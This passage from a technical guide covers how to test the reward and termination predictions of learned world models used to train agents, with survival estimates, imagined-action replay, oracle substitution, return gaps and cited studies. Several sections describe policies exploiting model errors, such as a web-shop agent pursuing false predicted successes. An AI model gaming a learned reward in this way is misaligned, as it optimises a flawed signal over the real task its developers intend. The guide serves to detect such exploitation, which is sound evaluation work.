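$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{d_k}{n_k}\right), \qquad \hat S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\left(1-\bar p_k\right)$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of real episodes still running at step $k$, $d_k is the number of those that terminate there, and $\bar p_k$ is the head's average predicted chance that they end at that step. The formula on the left is the Kaplan–Meier estimator from medical statistics. An episode stopped by a time limit drops out of $n_k$ without counting as an ending.

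The table shows an invented example of 200 episodes, divided into blocks of 100 steps. All cut-offs happen at the end of a block. The head predicts a 0.15% chance of ending at every step, about the true average rate.

| Steps | Running at start | Terminated | Cut off | Observed survival | Predicted survival | Observed, if cut-offs count as endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 200 | 10 | 0 | 95% | 86% | 95% |
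| 101–200 | 190 | 19 | 21 | 86% | 74% | 75% |
| 201–300 | 150 | 30 | 20 | 68% | 64% | 50% |
| 301–400 | 100 | 30 | 0 | 48% | 55% | 35% |

The head predicts roughly the right number of endings in total, but too many early and too few late. The gap after 100 steps is almost six standard errors, while the gap after 400 steps is less than two and could be chance. Time limits need separate treatment because even a perfect head would seem to miss many endings if measured against the last column.

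A termination head can match the observed curve exactly and still end the wrong episodes, for example by assigning the same chance of ending to a robot that is about to fall and one that is standing steadily. Two further checks can reveal this. One groups steps by their predicted chance of ending and compares that chance with how often episodes actually ended at those steps. The other measures precision and recall for endings.

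It also helps to average the predicted chance of ending over steps where the real episode can't end, and compare the result with 1 − γ, the level at which false endings do serious damage. For DreamerV3, 1 − γ is only 0.3%, which would look like an excellent error rate by most standards.

### Testing further into imagination

In the tests so far, the heads have received states corrected by real observations. To test them in imagination, the tester starts the model a few steps before a recorded event, feeds it the recorded actions but no further observations, and checks what it predicts at the step when the event occurred. Repeating this from each starting point between one and 15 steps before the event gives a score for each horizon. Rewards and endings need separate scores because the predicted chance of a crash can fade at a different rate from the predicted penalty.

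*Perception into Imagination* groups the horizons into steps 1–5, 6–10 and 11–15, weights the groups equally, and excludes any group with fewer than five distinct events. It averages four random rollouts per prediction so that one unlucky sample doesn't count as a missing reward.

The difference between the scores with and without real observations shows how much the predicted states contribute to the error. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* applied the same small classifier to both kinds of state in a driving task. The classifier's AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, fell from 0.85 with real observations to 0.71 after 15 imagined steps. Since the classifier stayed the same, the drop came from the predicted states. Disagreement among several models detected obstacles no better than chance, so it gave no warning. Some decline may be unavoidable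 because, as with the lander's crashes, even a perfect model can't always predict the exact step of an event.

### Testing on the current policy

Recordings come from older policies, but a policy that trains in the model moves toward whatever the model overrates, as the web-shop agent did with false successes. The tests therefore need to be repeated on rollouts from the current policy.

A judge's precision also depends on how often the policy succeeds, as with World-Env's success predictor. *OS-Themis* (2026), which is about judging agents that operate graphical interfaces, expresses this with the judge's recall ρ and its false-positive rate α, the share of failures it accepts. If the policy succeeds on a share $p$ of its attempts, then

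$$\text{precision} = \frac{\rho p}{\rho p + \alpha(1-p)}$$

If the judge accepts 90% of successes (ρ = 0.9) and 5% of failures (α = 0.05), its precision is 95% for a policy that succeeds half the time but only 67% for one that succeeds on a tenth of its attempts. Precision measured on expert demonstrations is therefore a poor guide to precision early in training. ρ and α transfer better between policies, until the policy learns to produce the failures that the judge accepts.

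### Replaying imagined actions

Ordinary recordings may contain none of the situations that the policy seeks out in imagination. Replay can test them:

1. Save a real starting state and let the policy act in the model from there.
2. Record its actions and the predicted rewards and endings.
3. Return the real environment to the same starting state and carry out the same actions.
4. Compare the real rewards and endings with the predicted ones.

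*Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* used this method to find the false successes in the web shop. The method requires an environment that can return to a saved state, which is easy in software but hard in a physical setting such as a kitchen. If the environment is random, a single replay shows only one of the possible outcomes.

The policy chose its later actions in response to imagined observations, so if the real shop shows a different page, the next recorded click may make no sense there. Replay therefore tests whether the predicted reward was right for that sequence of actions. The tester has to run the policy in the real environment to find out how well it does when it can react to real observations.

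It's also worth replaying the plans a planner rejected. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with models that have no reward head and score a plan by how close its predicted outcome comes to a goal image. It also scored a solution known to work. If that solution scored better than every plan the planner had tried, the failure came from the search; otherwise, it came from the scoring.

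On PushT, a block-pushing task, 17 of 20 failures came from the search. On the Metaworld robot-arm tasks, the known solution never scored better than the planner's candidates. When Jia and colleagues applied the same score to the real outcomes of the Metaworld plans, it separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.94. On the predicted outcomes, the AUC was 0.54, which is close to chance. The fault was therefore in the model's predictions, not the score. The equivalent test for a model with a reward head is to run the head on both the real frames from the replay and the imagined ones.

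A planner's success rate can hide such errors. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a planner that solved 91% of episodes in a maze task, although the plan it scored highest at the end of a search was no more likely to succeed than a random one. A wide search and frequent replanning from real observations made up for the poor scoring.

### The return gap and the ranking of policies

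The return gap is a policy's average return in the model minus its average return in the real environment. Both averages should use the same starting states and number of steps, and both should exclude the critic's estimate, which has its own errors. If the imagined return keeps rising during training while the real return stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the model.

The gap alone doesn't show which prediction is wrong, and errors can cancel. If false rewards add 20 points and false endings remove 20, the gap is zero. A small gap for one policy also doesn't guarantee a small gap for another. In the shop simulator, the gap differed between agents that had trained in it and agents that hadn't.

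A constant gap between imagined and real returns does no harm if the model is only used to choose between policies. For this purpose, the rank correlation between the two across several policies is a better measure. Five policies are too few, because chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.9 or higher about 4% of the time. Almost any model can rank an expert above random play, so the set should also include similar policies and, most importantly, some that were trained in the model.

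### Substituting the truth for one prediction

Unlike the preceding tests, oracle substitution measures how much a given error affects the return. It replaces one prediction with its true value and leaves the rest unchanged. For rewards and endings, the return is calculated four times: with the model's predictions for both, with only the true rewards, with only the true endings, and with the true values of both.

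A test needs to compute the predicted return with no corrections, with only rewards corrected, with only terminations corrected, and with both corrected, because one error can hide another. Suppose an episode's only reward is 100 points at step 50, and the model fails to predict that reward and also wrongly ends the episode at step 10. Correcting either error alone leaves the predicted return at zero, while correcting both raises it to 100.

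Liu and Tang applied the idea to single steps of Atari rollouts. They generated 60-step futures, ran the same actions in the real game, and then replaced a few generated transitions with the real ones. Their detector, which had to reach an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.90 on real frames, converted the result into a return. Across 44 combinations of model and game, the median results were:

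| Transitions replaced | Share of return error removed |
|---|---|
| Around real rewards and endings | 70% |
| The same number, chosen at random | 17% |
| The same number, with the largest squared pixel error | 15% |

The frames around events had slightly lower pixel errors than other frames, so image measures couldn't locate the mistakes that mattered. In some cases, though, most of the error came from frames away from events. In *Boxing*, DIAMOND predicted an average return of 6.67 when the real one was 2.31. Replacing the event frames removed only 12% of the error, while replacing all the others removed 72%, which suggests that DIAMOND was predicting rewards where none occurred.

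Replacing only the predicted endings removed a median of 0.7% of the return error. This is evidence against treating endings as equally important everywhere. But 60-step windows probably contain few endings, and Liu and Tang set no minimum accuracy for detecting them. The actions also came from recordings, so no policy could seek out missed endings.

### Why the largest error may not matter most

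Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, used substitution to compare two parts of a latent prediction error. Neither part is a reward or continuation head, but the design carries over. From one saved state, they ran 300 candidate plans in the simulator and in the model. The average predicted outcome is the centre, and each plan's difference from that average is its response. The total error splits exactly into an error in the centre and an error in the responses:

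$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j}\lVert p_j - z_j\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar p-\bar z\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j}\lVert (p_j-\bar p)-(z_j-\bar z)\rVert^2$$

where $K$ is the number of plans, $p_j$ and $z_j$ are the predicted and real outcomes of plan $j$, and the bars denote averages.

The smaller error can matter more, as an example with two plans on a line shows. The goal is at position 10, and the planner picks the plan predicted to end closer to it.

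| | Plan A ends at | Plan B ends at | Plan chosen | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 8 | 6 | A | 0 |
| Model's prediction | 3 | 5 | B | 13 |
| Centre corrected | 6 | 8 | B | 4 |
| Responses corrected | 5 | 3 | A | 9 |

Correcting the centre removes 9 of the 13 points of error, but the planner still chooses the wrong plan. Correcting the responses instead leads it to choose the right plan, even though more than twice as much error remains.

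Min and colleagues tested four kinds of model on four tasks, with 256 starting states per task. The centre made up most of the error in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. They judged the planner's choices by how well the scores ranked the plans and how close the 30 best-scored plans came to the goal. In six of those 14 combinations, correcting only the responses improved both measures more than correcting only the centre did. Correcting only the centre did not clearly work better on either measure in any of the 16.

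The rule doesn't always hold. With another model, LeWorldModel, the planner did better on two tasks after a correction to the centre. Shifting every prediction by the same amount can change the planner's choice if it moves the predictions past the goal. In the example, if the responses were correct but centred on 13, plan A would be at 14 and plan B at 12, and the planner would wrongly pick B.

Min and colleagues also scored the real outcomes instead of the predicted ones. On Reacher, this raised LeWorldModel's rank correlation with the true distance to the goal from 0.46 to 0.98. On Cube, the correlation stayed near zero even with real outcomes, so better predictions wouldn't help there without better scoring.

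Training also may not achieve the benefit seen under substitution. In one case, a new training objective reduced the response error on Reacher by 8.4%, but the planner's success rate changed by −2.3 points (interval −8.1 to 3.5). In comparisons with ordinary training for the same number of updates, no new objective clearly improved real planning.

### When there is no true reward to substitute

Substitution assumes that each imagined step has a true reward, but a generated state may never occur in reality. If a generated frame shows a bottle half merged with a cabinet, there is no correct answer to whether the robot has put the bottle on top of the cabinet.

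A frame can look ordinary and still show a success that the same actions wouldn't have produced in the real environment. A reward of 1 is then correct for the frame but wrong for the actions. Replaying the actions in the real environment gives the reward they actually earn, which is the one that matters if the policy will later act there. Comparing the predicted reward with this one combines errors in the reward head with errors in the dynamics, so replay can't test the head alone.

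Grading the head requires judging the generated state itself. If the model predicts object positions, a fixed rule can do this. For video, the judge has to be a person or another network, such as the success classifier in *WoVR*, and a network trained on real frames may fail on generated ones. It's best to report both comparisons and have people label a sample of generated endings, with "can't tell" as an option. A high share of "can't tell" answers suggests a problem with the model.

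### What three recent evaluations measure

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares generated robot video with recordings of the same actions. The benchmark has 335 episodes, including 60 in which a trained policy controlled the robot. About 40% of the attempts in the human-operated episodes fail, so a model that always generates success does badly. The benchmark scores whether the physical outcome is right, whether the arm and objects follow the real path, how closely the areas around them match the real images, and whether the arm is in the right place from every camera angle.

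None of these is a test of predicted rewards or endings. The outcome score comes closest, since a vision-language model checks whether, for example, the gripper is holding the cup. But Duan and colleagues take the end of each attempt from the real recording, so a model never has to recognize that an attempt is over. The outcome score also doesn't separate false successes from false failures.

The results show why outcomes need their own score. Over full episodes with one robot, the best model scored 97 out of 100 for the arm's position across cameras but 60 for physical outcomes. When the policy controlled the robot, that model followed the real paths much more closely than IRASim, another model (79 versus 52), but had a slightly lower outcome score (57 versus 62, with wide margins of error).

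Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026), in *VIScore*, try to predict a planner's success without running it. Their score multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1:

- **Veracity** compares the model's prediction error with the error the task can tolerate.
- **Influence** measures whether different actions lead to distinguishable predicted outcomes.
- **Sobriety** starts from an outcome that an expert really reached. A small search then looks for actions that the model predicts would get closer to that outcome than the expert's own actions did. If it finds some in 16 of 64 cases, sobriety is 0.75.

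The score's rank correlation with planning success was 0.91 across three tasks combined and 0.72 to 0.84 within each task, on models from training runs not used to design the score. According to the model card for *VIScore*, scoring a checkpoint takes about 7 seconds, roughly a twentieth of the time a real evaluation takes. The score doesn't cover rewards or endings, and Wu and colleagues warn that it misses discrete outcomes such as whether a gripper is holding an object. On the Cube task, where success depends on the grip, its correlation with success was −0.29 in one set of models, although success rates there varied too little to rank the models reliably. The score would have the same difficulty with a reward that depends on a single contact.

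Vesessook and Yang's *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* examines planners that look many steps ahead but carry out only the first few before planning again. Scoring the predicted state at the end of the full plan can make a usable model look bad, because the planner never carries out the plan that far. On two tasks, scoring the last step carried out fixed the problem. The study's "terminal" score refers to the end of the plan, not the end of an episode, so it doesn't test a continuation head. The same mistake is possible with rewards if a test averages over steps that the planner never uses.

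### Controls for apparent improvements

If an agent improves after someone repairs its world model, the repair may not be the reason. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a related claim. Some methods train a language agent to predict the next observation, on the theory that being able to predict its environment helps it act. They repeated this training with two controls. One rewarded the agent for matching a real observation from a different step, and the other gave rewards by coin flip. The table shows success rates for single attempts at the household game ALFWorld.

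| Training | Prediction accuracy | Success with a list of possible actions | Success without the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 0.02% |
| True next observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 9.0% |
| Mismatched observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 14.5% |
| Random reward | 52.8% | 30.4% | 14.3% |

With the list, agents trained on mismatched targets kept 89% of the improvement, even though their predictions were worse than before training. Without the list, agents trained on the true observations did worst of the three trained groups. All three kinds of training made the agents consider more alternatives and repeat themselves less, which probably explains much of the gain. Someone who compared only the first two rows would have attributed the whole gain to better predictions.

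The equivalent control for a reward head is to train another agent with the same rewards shuffled among attempts, which keeps rewards equally common but assigns them to the wrong attempts. If that agent improves as much as the one with unshuffled rewards, more accurate rewards did not cause the improvement. The random replacements in *Events, Not Pixels* and the displaced predictions in its recall test serve the same purpose.

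### An order for testing a new environment

For a new generative environment, it makes sense to run the cheap tests first and repair what they reveal before paying for real interaction:

1. **Test both heads on real observations.** Measure event precision and recall, and compare survival curves. With 64 reward events, a recall of 80% has a standard error of 5 points. At one event per 500 steps, that takes 32,000 recorded steps but no new interaction. A head that fails here has little chance in imagination.
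2. **Repeat the tests at each horizon.** Starting from 15 points before each of the 64 events, with four rollouts each, takes 3,840 short rollouts. The only cost is computing time.
3. **Substitute true rewards and endings along recorded actions.** This also needs no new interaction, and it shows which signal causes more of the return error on familiar behaviour.
4. **Replay the current policy's imagined attempts.** In the web shop, 1,024 attempts of at most 15 actions cost up to 15,360 real actions. Robots are much more expensive. The 275 human-operated episodes in *WorldOracle* amount to about nine hours of recording, before anyone annotates them. Replay should be repeated during training, because the errors change with the policy.
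5. **Measure the return gap and the ranking of policies.** Running five policies for 50 episodes each takes 250 real episodes. A success rate near 50% then has a standard error of 7 points, enough to detect serious exploitation but not to rank similar policies.
6. **Substitute true outcomes for many candidate plans.** This applies only to planners, and it requires an environment that can return to a saved state. The design used by Min and colleagues takes 76,800 real executions per task.
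7. **Retrain with true rewards and simulated observations.** This is the most direct test of what wrong rewards cost the agent. In the web shop, 30 updates with true rewards involve 3,840 attempts and up to 57,600 real actions. Several runs are necessary to separate the effect from luck in training, along with the shuffled-reward control. For endings, the corresponding run keeps the predicted rewards and replaces only the continuation flags.
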